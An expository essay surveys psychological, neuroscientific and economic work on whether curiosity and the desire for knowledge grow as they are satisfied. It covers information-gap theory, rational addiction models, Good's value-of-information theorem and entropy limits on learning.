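If the desire for knowledge grows as it is fulfilled, people who learn about a subject should become more eager to learn about it and, for example, give up more time or money for further answers. The increase should also outlast any single answer. Someone halfway through a detective story is keener to know who the murderer is than she was on the first page, but that curiosity ends on the last page and is weak evidence about whether she will want to read another.

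Psychologists have mostly studied the kind of curiosity that ends on the last page.

### Noticing a gap

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Someone who knows three of the fifty US state capitals will probably think of herself as knowing three, while someone who knows 47 will probably think of himself as missing three, which bothers him. Learning can therefore make people more curious by drawing their attention to what they still don't know.

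Boris Smus, in a summary also called *The Psychology of Curiosity*, describes three experiments that support the theory:

- Participants uncovered the cells of a grid. For some of them, each cell hid part of a single animal, and for others each cell hid a different animal. Those with the single animal uncovered more cells.
- Participants saw a list of five US states generated by one hidden rule and a list of ten generated by another. They preferred to learn the rule behind the longer list.
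- One group guessed which states lay furthest east, north and south, and got immediate feedback. They became more curious than a group that had not guessed.

The grid experiment comes closest to showing that curiosity grows with learning, since each piece of the animal makes the remaining pieces more informative until the participant recognizes the animal. The lists show only that people prefer an answer that explains more. In the guessing experiment, participants learned some geography and also found out how little they knew, so we can't tell which made them curious.

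Smus also reports a study in which schoolchildren worked in groups designed to produce either disagreement or consensus. In the disagreeing groups, 45 per cent of the children gave up recess to watch a film, compared with 18 per cent in the consensus groups. This choice is a better measure of desire than a rating because the children had to give something up. However, the groups differed in how much they argued, not in how much they knew.

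Over a longer period, Loewenstein's theory predicts that curiosity will rise and fall repeatedly. A beginner notices a gap in her knowledge, becomes curious, and loses interest as the gap closes, until some discovery shows her how much more there is to know. Her curiosity would grow over a lifetime only if each peak were higher than the last, which the theory does not guarantee.

A later mathematical version of the theory, Golman and Loewenstein's *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge* (2014), doesn't settle the matter either. It distinguishes "activated" questions, which a person is aware of, from "latent" ones, which have not occurred to her. A professor who wonders how many of her students liked her teaching has an activated question. Looking at her ratings answers it, but might also activate latent questions. Golman and Loewenstein mostly assume that a person's surroundings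 determine which questions are activated, and they do not model growing awareness. Their model therefore leaves out the step in which answers raise new questions, which Rescher made into a general principle.

### Forty trivia questions

*The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2009) tested the theory on 19 students at the California Institute of Technology, who read 40 trivia questions in a brain scanner. For each question, the students silently guessed the answer, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100 per cent, and then saw the answer.

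Curiosity followed an inverted U. Students were most curious when they were about 50 per cent confident, and less curious when they had no idea or were sure. The fitted curve was:

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

Here P is confidence, written as a fraction, and curiosity is measured in standard deviations from the student's own average. The curve rises from −0.49 when P is 0 to a peak of about 0.52 when P is 0.46, then falls to −0.88 when P is 1.

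In another experiment, 30 students were given 50 questions and had to spend a token or wait to see each answer. Ten of them had 25 tokens, each of which bought one answer, so buying one answer meant giving up another. The other 20 had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for each answer, without knowing how long it would take, or else skip it. Students in both groups chose to see the answer more often when they were more curious, and the correlation was significant for 28 of the 30 individually. A one-standard-deviation increase in curiosity was associated with 3.7 seconds of extra waiting.

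Kang and colleagues suggest that a small "priming dose" of information increases the hunger for more, while knowing a lot is like being full. The rising half of the curve fits this idea, but it compares different questions, not the same student before and after learning something. A student might be half sure of an answer about football and clueless about one on opera because he has always cared more about football, in which case his interest would explain his knowledge.

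The curve also doesn't show that people are most curious when they have most to learn. If a question has 100 equally likely answers, a person's uncertainty about it is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. If she then gives one answer a 50 per cent chance and divides the rest equally among the other 99, her uncertainty falls to about 4.3 bits. She has less left to learn, yet the curve predicts that she will be more curious. Her uncertainty about whether her guess is right does peak near 50 per cent confidence, so the students may partly have wanted to know how well they had done.

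A third experiment, with 16 students, tested memory. Twelve of them came back 11 to 16 days later. On questions they had first guessed wrong, they recalled the answer better when they had been more curious about it. Curiosity may therefore help people learn, but desire would grow with knowledge only if learning also made them more curious.

### Watching a drawing take shape

Hsiung (2023) tracked people's curiosity as they learned. Participants watched a line drawing gradually take shape, guessed what it would be and chose whether to keep watching. According to Duke Today's *What Animated Taco Reveals About Curiosity and Patience* (2023), 2,043 adults each watched 25 of these 30-second videos, which ended in something recognisable such as a taco or a dog.

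Curiosity changed over the course of a single drawing, but its relationship to confidence depended on whether the viewer's guess was right and how much people's guesses about that drawing varied. Curiosity therefore does not always follow an inverted U as people learn.

Participants could also press a "spoiler" button to see the finished drawing at once, and they were less likely to press it when they were curious. They seem to have wanted to find out for themselves, not just to have the answer. This fits poorly with the comparison to hunger, since hungry people don't usually want to wait for food. It is closer to Callicles's view that the pleasure lies in the pouring.

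### When is it useful to be curious?

Some evidence links curiosity to novelty rather than partial knowledge. Young children, for example, play longer with new toys than with familiar ones. Engineers also build a preference for novelty into some artificial learners. Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, try to explain why curiosity is sometimes greatest for completely new things and sometimes for partly known ones.

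They imagine an agent that may meet any of n things again, and gets a reward whenever it responds correctly to one of them. It can't learn about all of them, so it should explore whichever would add most to the value of its knowledge. They propose that people approximate this through curiosity.

In a simple model, the answer depends on the environment. Suppose that after h encounters with something, a person responds to it correctly with probability 1 − e^(−h), and that she will need to respond to it in future with probability p. The value of a little more learning is then proportional to p·e^(−h). If p is the same for everything, this value is greatest when h = 0, so she should be most curious about what is new. But if she is more likely to meet familiar things again, so that p is proportional to h, the value is proportional to h·e^(−h). This is zero for something completely new and greatest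 when h = 1, where she responds correctly about 63 per cent of the time.

A quiz contestant whose questions come at random from an encyclopedia should therefore read the entries she knows least about. A doctor whose future patients will resemble his past ones should read about the illnesses he has seen a few times and understands only partly. Dubey and Griffiths report that their experiments confirmed their predictions.

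On this account, learning a little about a subject increases curiosity only in environments like the doctor's, and learning more eventually reduces it. Because the number of things to learn is finite, someone who mastered them all would have no reason to be curious. Dubey and Griffiths don't say whether people want knowledge for its own sake or for its rewards, but their model justifies curiosity by its usefulness. Hobbes and Spinoza described a desire that doesn't need this justification.

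Dubey and Griffiths also cite an experiment by Adrien Baranes and colleagues in which people free to choose their own tasks started with easy ones and moved on to harder ones. This doesn't necessarily mean their desire grew, since a person can choose harder crosswords every year without wanting to do crosswords any more than before.

### Learning to expect more from answers

For curiosity about particular facts to become a lasting devotion to a subject, each answer has to affect how much the person wants the next one. Murayama (2022), in *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition*, proposes a feedback loop that could do this. He points out that psychologists have largely studied curiosity and interest separately, and tries to explain both as results of learning from reward:

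1. A person notices a gap in her knowledge and expects that filling it will be rewarding.
2. She looks for the answer.
3. If the answer is rewarding, she expects more from similar information in future.
4. Her new knowledge also makes her aware of further gaps, and the process starts again.

This resembles the argument we can construct from Aquinas's remarks on pleasure and attention, but Murayama's loop works through what a person expects to gain from knowing.

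Learning from reward would not by itself make her desire grow forever. In a common model, a person's expectation moves part of the way towards the reward she gets. Suppose she expects answers about ferns to be worth 2, they are worth 6, and each answer moves her expectation halfway to 6. Her expectation rises to 4, then 5, then 5.5, but never exceeds 6. For it to rise past 6, the answers would have to become more rewarding. This could happen if an expert enjoys a detail whose importance a beginner would miss.

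There is some evidence that people's reactions to answers affect what they remember. Fastrich (2017), in *The Role of Interest in Memory for Trivia Questions*, measured participants' interest before and after they saw each answer, and tested their memory a week later. People remembered more when they had been interested beforehand, mostly because they were also interested in the answer once they saw it. But the study tested memory for answers people had already seen, not whether enjoying an answer makes them want new ones, which the loop requires.

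### Wanting more without enjoying it more

People can also want an answer much more than they enjoy having it. Loewenstein lists a tendency to disappoint as one of curiosity's main characteristics. In four experiments, *The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) found that curiosity could lead people to expose themselves to unpleasant things, including electric shocks, for no apparent benefit.

In 1993 the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that addictive drugs can make the brain's dopamine system more sensitive, so that the drugs and anything associated with them trigger this kind of wanting more and more strongly. They called this incentive sensitisation. On their theory, the user doesn't have to like the drug any more than before, and may like it less.

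Much of the evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine won't look for food, but they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, makes rats work harder for sugar when they encounter a cue for it, but they don't show more signs of liking it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025), Robinson and Berridge defend the theory and argue that the sensitisation is long-lasting, although only some people are vulnerable to it.

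If learning had a similar effect, a person could become more and more eager for information without enjoying it more. She might check the news more often every year and find it less satisfying each time. She would resemble the man who drinks in a dream more than Gregory's Moses, who gets what he wants at each stage. But the theory is about drugs, and the idea that acquiring knowledge can sensitise anyone is conjecture.

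Kang and colleagues' results don't settle this. They found that curiosity correlated with activity in the caudate, a brain region involved in anticipating rewards, and they took the students' willingness to spend tokens and time on answers as further evidence that answers are rewarding. But this willingness reflects how much the students wanted the answers, not how much they enjoyed them. The researchers found no corresponding activity in the nucleus accumbens, but with only 19 students scanned, this is weak evidence against a link to sensitisation.

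An experimenter would need to measure wanting and enjoyment separately over a long period to distinguish Murayama's loop from sensitisation. If the loop explains a woman's growing curiosity about birds, she should be willing to pay more for answers because she has found them rewarding, and less if they become dull. If sensitisation explains it, she should be willing to pay more even if she enjoys the answers no more than before, and reminders of birds should still make her want answers after the answers have become dull.

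### From single facts to a lifetime

The experiments suggest that knowing something about a question can make people more curious about its answer. They don't show that learning the answer strengthens people's desire for knowledge in general. Most measured curiosity about single facts over a few minutes, using delays of a week or two only for memory tests. Gregory and Spinoza, by contrast, were writing about how a person's desires develop over a lifetime.

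We also can't settle the matter by comparing experts with beginners. People who know a lot about ferns are probably more curious about them than other people, but many will have studied ferns because they were already curious. *Does repetition enhance curiosity to learn trivia question answers?* (2025) concerns whether repeating a question makes people more curious, but this wouldn't be a good test of the effect of knowledge, because someone who hears a question twice hasn't learned anything more about its subject.

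A better test would randomly assign beginners to study either ferns or mosses for a year, then let both groups spend free evenings on new questions about either plant. If studying ferns makes people want to know more about them, the fern group should spend more evenings on ferns than the moss group does. The experimenters would also need to repeat the offer over several years and count the evenings separately from the questions people say they want answered. Otherwise they could not distinguish having more questions from becoming more devoted to one.

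## How can a desire that grows with its fulfilment be modelled?

Suppose people who study ferns give up more evenings to them every year. No utility function u(c), where c is the number of hours a person spends on ferns in a week, can describe this growing desire. If her free time, her income and the price of fern books stay the same, she faces the same choice with the same function every week, so she has no reason to choose more hours than before.

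Increasing marginal utility doesn't solve the problem. If u = c², the third hour in a week is worth more to her than the second, but the following week she starts again from the first hour. Adding up the discounted utilities of many weeks doesn't help either, because the value of each week's hours still depends on that week alone. According to *Everything in Moderation*, such models are widely acknowledged to be unrealistic.

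When the economist Alfred Marshall stated the law of diminishing marginal utility, he remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become (quoted in Stigler and Becker, 1977, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*). He considered this consistent with the law, because the law assumes that the man's tastes have had no time to change.

### A stock of past consumption

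Economists usually deal with this by adding a second variable, S, which is a stock that summarises past consumption. In each period a share d of the stock decays, and each unit consumed adds an amount a:

next period's S = (1 − d)S + ac

For the fern enthusiast, S might be what she knows about ferns and d the rate at which she forgets it.

For example, let u = cS − c²/2. The marginal utility of c is then S − c, so a larger stock makes each unit more valuable. Suppose that consumption is free and the agent considers only the present period. She consumes until another unit would add no utility, at c = S. Next period's stock is therefore (1 − d + a)S.

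If d = 0.2 and a = 0.3, her appetite grows by 10 per cent a period. Starting from 10 units, she wants 11 in the next period, 12.1 the period after, and about 26 after ten periods. If a = 0.1 instead, her appetite shrinks by 10 per cent a period, to about 3.5 units after ten. Consuming still strengthens her appetite, because it would have shrunk by 20 per cent a period if she had abstained. But her appetite grows over time only if fulfilment adds to the stock faster than the stock decays.

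This person has a satiation point in every period. When S is 10, for example, she prefers 10 units to 11. A desire can therefore grow over time and still be satiable at any given moment. The linear agent in the coin-flip example, by contrast, has an insatiable desire that does not grow.

The property behind the example is called adjacent complementarity. For a short-sighted person, it means that the marginal utility of consuming now rises with S. Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal introduced the concept in *Optimum Growth with Intertemporally Dependent Preferences* (1973) to study how consumption at one time affects the desire for it at others. In their model, utility depends on current consumption and on the standard of living people are used to, which is an average of past consumption weighted towards recent periods. Someone who expects a large dinner shows adjacent complementarity if she eats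 a small breakfast and a large lunch, because she eats more at the meal closest to dinner. A large breakfast and a small lunch would show distant complementarity.

### Learning to enjoy music

Stigler and Becker apply the idea of a stock to Marshall's music lover. They suggest that he values "music appreciation", which he produces from his time and his skill as a listener, rather than the time spent listening. Listening adds to his stock of skill, so each later hour produces more appreciation. He then consumes more appreciation because it takes less time to produce, although he values it exactly as he did before.

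This supplies a step missing from Spinoza's argument, which moved from being capable of understanding to desiring it. Greater ability makes understanding easier to gain, so someone who already values it will seek more. It also explains why people who can do long division may feel no urge to, since making something easier has little effect on people who don't want it.

Greater appreciation of music need not lead to more listening. Suppose a woman used to get 10 units of appreciation from an hour of music and now gets 20. She used to listen for 10 hours a week, for 100 units. Each unit now takes half as long, which may lead her to want more. If she wants 300 units, she will listen for 15 hours, but if she wants 150, she will listen for only 7.5. Her listening time rises only if her demand is elastic, which here means that the amount she wants more than doubles. Stigler and Becker also expect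 the habit to be stronger in the young, because older people have fewer years left to use any skill they acquire.

Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use makes each dose less effective. If a dose used to give a user 10 units of euphoria and now gives 5, each unit costs twice as much. He might cut back from 100 units to 80, but he would then need 16 doses instead of 10. The theory of incentive sensitisation also predicts that use rises while euphoria falls, but it attributes this to the drug increasing wanting directly.

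### Harmful and beneficial addictions

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy define a person as potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. Their examples include cocaine and cigarettes, but also work, music, jogging and religion. An addiction is harmful if the stock of past consumption lowers utility or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them.

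This effect is separate from the stock's influence on appetite. In the free-consumption example, a person with a stock of 10 consumes 10 units and has a utility of 50, which rises to 60.5 one period later, so the habit is beneficial. Suppose that the stock also does damage, so that u = cS − c²/2 − S². The new term doesn't depend on c, so a short-sighted person makes the same choices as before and her appetite still grows by 10 per cent a period. But her utility falls from −50 in the first period to −60.5 in the next. If she abstained in the first period, her utility in that period would be −100. Consuming is always better for her at the time, even though the habit makes her steadily worse off.

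Some critics objected that a theory of rational addiction implies that addicts are happy. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and that addicts would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming.

The example changes if the person looks ahead. Suppose she plans to abstain for good and is considering a single exception. One unit now is worth S to her. It also adds 0.3 to her stock, and each unit of stock does 2S of damage per period, although both the addition and the rest of the stock decay at a rate of 0.2. If time is continuous and she discounts the future at a rate σ, the total damage comes to 0.6S/(σ + 0.4). There are then three possibilities:

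- If σ is below 0.2, the damage outweighs the benefit and she abstains.
- If σ is between 0.2 and 1, she consumes, but not enough to maintain the stock, so her appetite dwindles.
- If σ is above 1, her appetite grows without limit.

So for people who look ahead, the fact that marginal utility rises with S isn't enough to produce an addiction. Becker and Murphy's general condition, adapted to this example, is:

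(σ + 2d)·u_cS > −a·u_SS

Here u_cS is how much an extra unit of stock raises the marginal utility of consumption, and −u_SS is how fast the stock's marginal effect on utility falls as the stock grows. In the example, u_cS is 1 and −u_SS is 2, which gives the threshold of σ = 0.2. The condition doesn't depend on whether the stock is good or bad for the person overall, so it applies to both harmful and beneficial addictions.

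Discounting affects which kind of addiction people choose. Someone who cares little about the future underrates both the damage from a harmful habit and the rewards of a beneficial one. Becker and Murphy conclude that drug addicts tend to focus on the present, while joggers and religious people tend to focus on the future.

### Tipping points

Becker and Murphy's main innovation is their use of unstable steady states. A steady state is a level of consumption that exactly replaces what the stock loses through decay. It is unstable if a small departure from it grows.

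In the earlier example of the short-sighted person whose habit does no damage, with d = 0.2 and a = 0.3, suppose each unit she consumes now also subtracts 2 from her utility. She then consumes S − 2 units, and next period's stock is 1.1S − 0.6. If her stock is 6, it stays there, because she consumes 4 units, which add 1.2 to the stock and replace the 1.2 that decays. If her stock is 7, it rises to 7.1, then 7.21, and keeps growing. If it is 5, it falls to 4.9, then 4.79, and keeps falling until she gives up the good altogether.

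Two people with the same utility function can therefore develop opposite habits because their pasts differ slightly. A temporary shock can also have a permanent effect if, for example, a period of stress raises someone's stock from 5 to 7, past the tipping point of 6. Becker and Murphy mention American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped after returning home, but many did not. A change in price moves the tipping point itself. If the cost in the example falls from 2 to 1, the tipping point falls from 6 to 3, and everyone with a stock between 3 and 6 goes from giving up the good to consuming more and more of it.

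The growth need not continue forever. If the stock's effect on appetite weakens as the stock gets larger, consumption rises to a second, stable steady state. People then tend to consume either almost nothing or a lot, as Becker and Murphy say they do with cigarettes and cocaine. Similarly, in a model of how people learn to enjoy ferns, curiosity could rise sharply once a beginner knew enough, and later level off.

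The assumption that past consumption increases appetite also has some biological support. *A Theory of Natural Addiction* (Smith and Tasnádi, 2005) reviews biomedical research on how opiates act in the mammalian brain and concludes that it supports adjacent complementarity, at least for opiates.

### When past consumption reduces appetite

A stock of past consumption can also weaken desire, as a recent meal does. The economists Manel Baucells and Rakesh Sarin model this in *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, where past consumption leaves a satiation level y, and the utility of consuming more is the utility it adds above that level. Suppose a total of x units has utility √x. Nine units then add √9 − √0 = 3 for a person with y = 0, but only √25 − √16 = 1 for someone with y = 16 from recent consumption. Satiation fades with time, so after a long enough break nine units add 3 again.

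This model, like the models of addiction, uses a stock of past consumption, but here the stock has the opposite effect on appetite. One person can be subject to both effects. In *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, Baucells and Sarin (2007) track satiation and habituation separately. They use the model to explain the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to get used to improvements in their lives and end up little happier. Part of their explanation is projection bias, the mistake of expecting future tastes to resemble present ones. A later version, *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation*, also considers the craving that follows abstinence and the conflict between wanting variety and keeping to a habit.

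Using two stocks helps to model the chess player who is tired of one opening but eager to study another. Her satiation with the opening could build up and fade quickly, while her love of chess builds up and fades slowly. An experimenter would then see her interest decline over an afternoon, but might see it grow over ten years.

A model with two stocks can also produce cycles. Becker and Murphy explain binge eating by assuming that eating builds up both an appetite for food, which fades quickly, and weight, which fades slowly and discourages eating. The person overeats until her weight makes her cut back, and her appetite then stays low until she has lost enough weight. In *Intertemporally dependent preferences and optimal dynamic behavior*, Mitra and Nishimura (2006) show that complementarity between neighbouring periods can cause lasting fluctuations where a model without it would predict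 a steady approach to one level.

### Learners that are never content

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people get used to good things and compare what they have with something better. They suspected that these habits help people learn, and tested the idea on simulated reinforcement learners. They separated the objective reward r, which measures success at the task, from a subjective reward, which the agent learns from:

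subjective reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of its action, so the second term compares the reward with the agent's expectations. The third compares the reward with an aspiration level ρ, which the designer sets. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary learner has w₂ = w₃ = 0.

In one set of simulations, agents moved around a grid with walls, looking for a square with food. The food was worth 1, poisoned squares −1, and everything else 0. For each environment, the researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that produced the most objective reward. The table gives the average total for the best agent of each type. Lifetimes ranged from 2,500 to 12,500 steps and the grids differed in difficulty, so the totals are best compared within a row.

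| Environment | Objective reward only | Expectations only | Aspiration only | Expectations and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7 grid, agent jumps to a random square after reaching the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7 grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13 grid, agent jumps to a random square after reaching the food | under 103 | under 103 | 103 | 130 |

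Aspirations helped because they made the agents explore. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 gets a subjective reward of −0.9 on an empty square. It soon values that square below untried squares, which still have a value of 0, so it moves on. An ordinary learner gets 0 on every empty square and has to find the food by chance.

Aspirations and expectations also helped when the food moved. With a discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary learner that stays at the food comes to value that square at 100, and takes a long time to unlearn this once the food has gone. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 values the square at only 5, so it leaves sooner.

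In the large grid, however, the agents with only an aspiration sometimes learned to avoid the food, because reaching it sent them back to squares they had come to value very negatively. Adding expectations corrected this, because an agent that expects a bad result gets a positive subjective reward when the result is neutral.

Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as a rough measure of happiness, though they acknowledge that this blurs the difference between wanting and liking. By this measure, the most successful agents were usually somewhat unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be content on empty squares and probably never find the food.

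Performance and subjective reward conflicted most clearly in a different task, in which agents chose repeatedly among ten options whose average payoffs drifted at random. The most successful agent had an aspiration level that rose at every step, and its subjective reward fell throughout its life. It earned 34,609 on average, compared with 32,220 for the ordinary learner and 30,880 for an agent with a fixed aspiration level, although each average had a standard deviation of about 10,000. In another task, with ten options that were nearly equally good, aspirations lowered subjective reward without improving performance.

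These results don't show that insatiability is generally the best way to learn. The researchers chose the aspiration levels to suit each environment, and the best fixed levels in the grids ranged from 0.001 to 0.9. When payoffs didn't change, a standard algorithm that favours options whose estimated payoffs are uncertain did better than any agent with aspirations.

A rising aspiration level also doesn't amount to a growing desire. Subtracting the same number from every reward available at a given step doesn't change their order or the differences between them, so the agent's preference for food over an empty square grows no stronger. The agent just needs more reward for its subjective reward to be positive. In the drifting task, the level also rose on a schedule set by the researchers, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

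### Have the person's tastes changed?

Stigler and Becker claim that tastes are stable over time and similar among people. Callahan (2001), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, finds this startling. If he liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, he would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed. The models in this section seem open to the same complaint. When the stock S is 10, the person in the first example ranks amounts of the good by 10c − c²/2, and when it is 11 she ranks them by 11c − c²/2. One can describe this as a fixed function of c and S or as a changed taste.

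Stigler and Becker defend their description as useful. An economist who can appeal to changing tastes can explain any behaviour, but one who holds tastes fixed has to look for changes in prices and incomes, and can be wrong about them. They admit that their hypothesis has no direct proof.

Becker and Murphy also argue that the difference is more than verbal. In their theory, people plan present and future consumption together, so they should smoke less today if they expect cigarettes to become more expensive next year. A short-sighted smoker would not respond until the price rose. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy looked for this effect in annual cigarette sales by US state from 1955 to 1985. They found that higher prices in one period reduced consumption in others, and estimated that a permanent 10 per cent price rise reduces consumption by 4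 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run.

Cutting down before a price rise is evidence that smokers look ahead, but not that their tastes are stable. A smoker who expected her taste for cigarettes to grow with use, and who cared about her future self, would do the same. The larger long-run response is even weaker evidence, because short-sighted smokers would also show it if their appetite depended on past smoking.

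The fixed function, unlike a series of changing tastes, allows a comparison between having a habit and not having it. Without a way to compare utility at different levels of S, we could not call one addiction harmful and another beneficial, or work out whether an acquired taste was worth acquiring. But a critic can reply that the difficulty lies in making this comparison. Someone who is indifferent to opera and is deciding whether to become an opera lover has to judge the change by her present taste, her future taste or some third standard. Using u(c, S) assumes that there is a right answer without explaining where it comes from.

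The theory can also fit more behaviour than Stigler and Becker's defence suggests, because nobody can observe S directly. If only past smoking added to the stock, all teenagers who had never smoked would have a stock of zero. Becker and Murphy avoid this by assuming that other events in people's lives can add to it. Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) includes a second stock for social influences. These additions make the theory more realistic, but they also make it easier to explain any behaviour after the fact, which was Stigler and Becker's complaint about changing tastes.

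Other theories deny that addicts follow a single consistent plan. In some, a person has competing selves, and the self that wants to quit joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the one that wants to drink. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, assume that mechanisms such as attention can affect behaviour independently of preferences. Becker and Murphy, by contrast, compare addicts who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and think both will act once they find a way to make the benefits exceed the costs. If Bernheim and Rangel are right, however, a person could consume more and more of something without wanting it more, so rising consumption alone would not show that a desire had grown.

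## Can a learner run out of things to want to know?

In models of consumption, whether an appetite grows or fades depends largely on numbers the modeller chooses. For knowledge, we can instead calculate how much the next piece of information is worth to a learner and see whether that value ever falls to zero. The answer depends on whether she wants knowledge to make better choices or for its own sake.

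### Free information never hurts, on average

Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments. One will cure her patient, which has a utility of 100, and the other will do nothing, which has a utility of 0. She thinks each is equally likely to be the cure, so choosing now has an expected utility of 50. A test that identifies the right treatment 80 per cent of the time raises this to 80, so if the test is free, she should use it.

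The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Suppose an agent can choose an act now, or first do a free experiment with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. The two options have these expected utilities:

- Choosing now: the maximum, over all acts, of Σ P(Eₖ) × (expected utility of the act given Eₖ)
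- Choosing afterwards: Σ P(Eₖ) × (the maximum, over all acts, of expected utility given Eₖ)

An agent who waits for a result can pick the best act for that result, instead of committing now to one act for every result. Waiting can't leave her worse off on average, because she could still pick the same act every time. It leaves her better off unless one act would be best whatever the result.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a gambler should bet on a horse using everything he knows about it rather than just the fact that a champion jockey is riding. The question arises because each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had given a similar argument in 1931. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note from the 1920s published long after his death (Ramsey 1990), contains an even earlier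 proof.

The theorem has assumptions that are easy to miss. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, notes that the experiment must not change the thing it investigates, as happens when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, lights a match to make sure it is dry. The agent must also be certain that she will respond rationally to what she learns. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes another exception, a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography but would change her mind if she found out who the villain was. She is better off choosing between the books without knowing. The traditional reply, which Wheeler reports as Bayesian lore, is that learning in such cases has a hidden downside, here the lost suspense, so the information was never free.

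That reply works less well for evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. Suppose you can take a closed box, with or without a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box only if she expected you to leave the $1,000. An evidential decision theorist leaves it, because doing so is evidence that the box is full. But Skyrms notes that such an agent would refuse a free look inside before choosing. The agent knows that after looking, they would take the $1,000 whatever they saw, and people who take it have usually found the box empty. Good's theorem also fails for some agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities, according to *Can free evidence be bad?*.

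Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that a rational agent never has a reason to refuse free information, not that she always wants more. Once no possible result would change the doctor's choice of treatment, another free test is worth nothing to her, however much she still doesn't know about the disease.

### Stopping when tests cost something

If the doctor can repeat the test and its errors are independent, she should follow the majority of the results. Her expected utility is 80 after one or two tests, 89.6 after three or four, and 94.2 after five. It can never exceed 100, so if every test costs the same amount, she will eventually be better off stopping.

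She should stop when no plan for further testing is worth its expected cost. If she stops as soon as the next test alone is worth less than it costs, she may stop too early. The second test on its own is worth nothing, because if it agrees with the first, she makes the same choice as before, and if it disagrees, she is back at even odds. But the second and third tests together are worth 9.6. If each test costs 3, ordering three leaves her with 80.6, compared with 77 for ordering only one and 79.2 for ordering five.

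In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found a more general reason why returns to information can increase at first. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001) conclude in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that the marginal value must then rise over some range, unless the information is useless in any amount.

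Suppose a forecaster announces a probability a of rain and incurs a penalty of 400(a − s)², where s is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. With no information she says 50 per cent and loses 100. A signal that is right with probability ½ + θ/2 lets her move her forecast up or down by θ/2, which reduces her expected loss to 100(1 − θ²). The signal is therefore worth 100θ². A signal that is right 55 per cent of the time is worth 1, one that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth 4, and a perfect one is worth 100. A weak signal is worth so little because it moves her best forecast only slightly, and a slight move away from the best choice makes very little difference to expected utility.

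Chade and Schlee explain that the result requires the probabilities of the signals to change smoothly as information increases from nothing, and the best choice to change continuously with them. The doctor's choice doesn't change continuously. Because she starts at even odds, even very weak evidence can switch her from one treatment to the other, and a test that is right 55 per cent of the time is already worth 5. If she had started out 70 per cent confident in one treatment, no test with an accuracy of 70 per cent or less could have changed her mind, so such tests would be worthless to her.

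When information has increasing returns, people don't buy it in small quantities, and they tend to specialise in producing it. But whether returns increase depends partly on how we measure information. If we measure the forecaster's signal by θ² instead of θ, every unit is worth the same. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural measure of the amount of information makes its marginal returns diminish throughout, while another almost never does.

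This is a rational counterpart to the "priming dose" that Kang and colleagues suggested, since a little knowledge can make more knowledge worth pursuing. But the forecaster wants to avoid penalties exactly as much as before, so her desire hasn't grown. Her demand for information also has a limit, since no amount of it is worth more to her than certainty about the rain.

### Counting knowledge in bits

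Someone who wants knowledge for itself has no decision to settle, so we need another measure of what she gets from learning. If she gives the possible hypotheses probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, her uncertainty in bits, called entropy, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The information gain from an observation is the amount by which it reduces H. This gain can be negative. A person who is 90 per cent sure of something has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and evidence that lowers her confidence to 50 per cent raises her uncertainty to 1 bit. But if she updates her beliefs correctly, the gain she expects before looking is never negative.

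This limits how much she can expect to learn. Let H₀ be her entropy at the start and Hₙ her entropy after n observations. Her expected gains add up to H₀ minus the expected value of Hₙ, because the intermediate entropies cancel. Hₙ cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed H₀. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, H₀ is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Each reliable yes-or-no test that splits the remaining hypotheses evenly gives her 1 bit, so after ten such tests she knows the answer and has nothing left to want.

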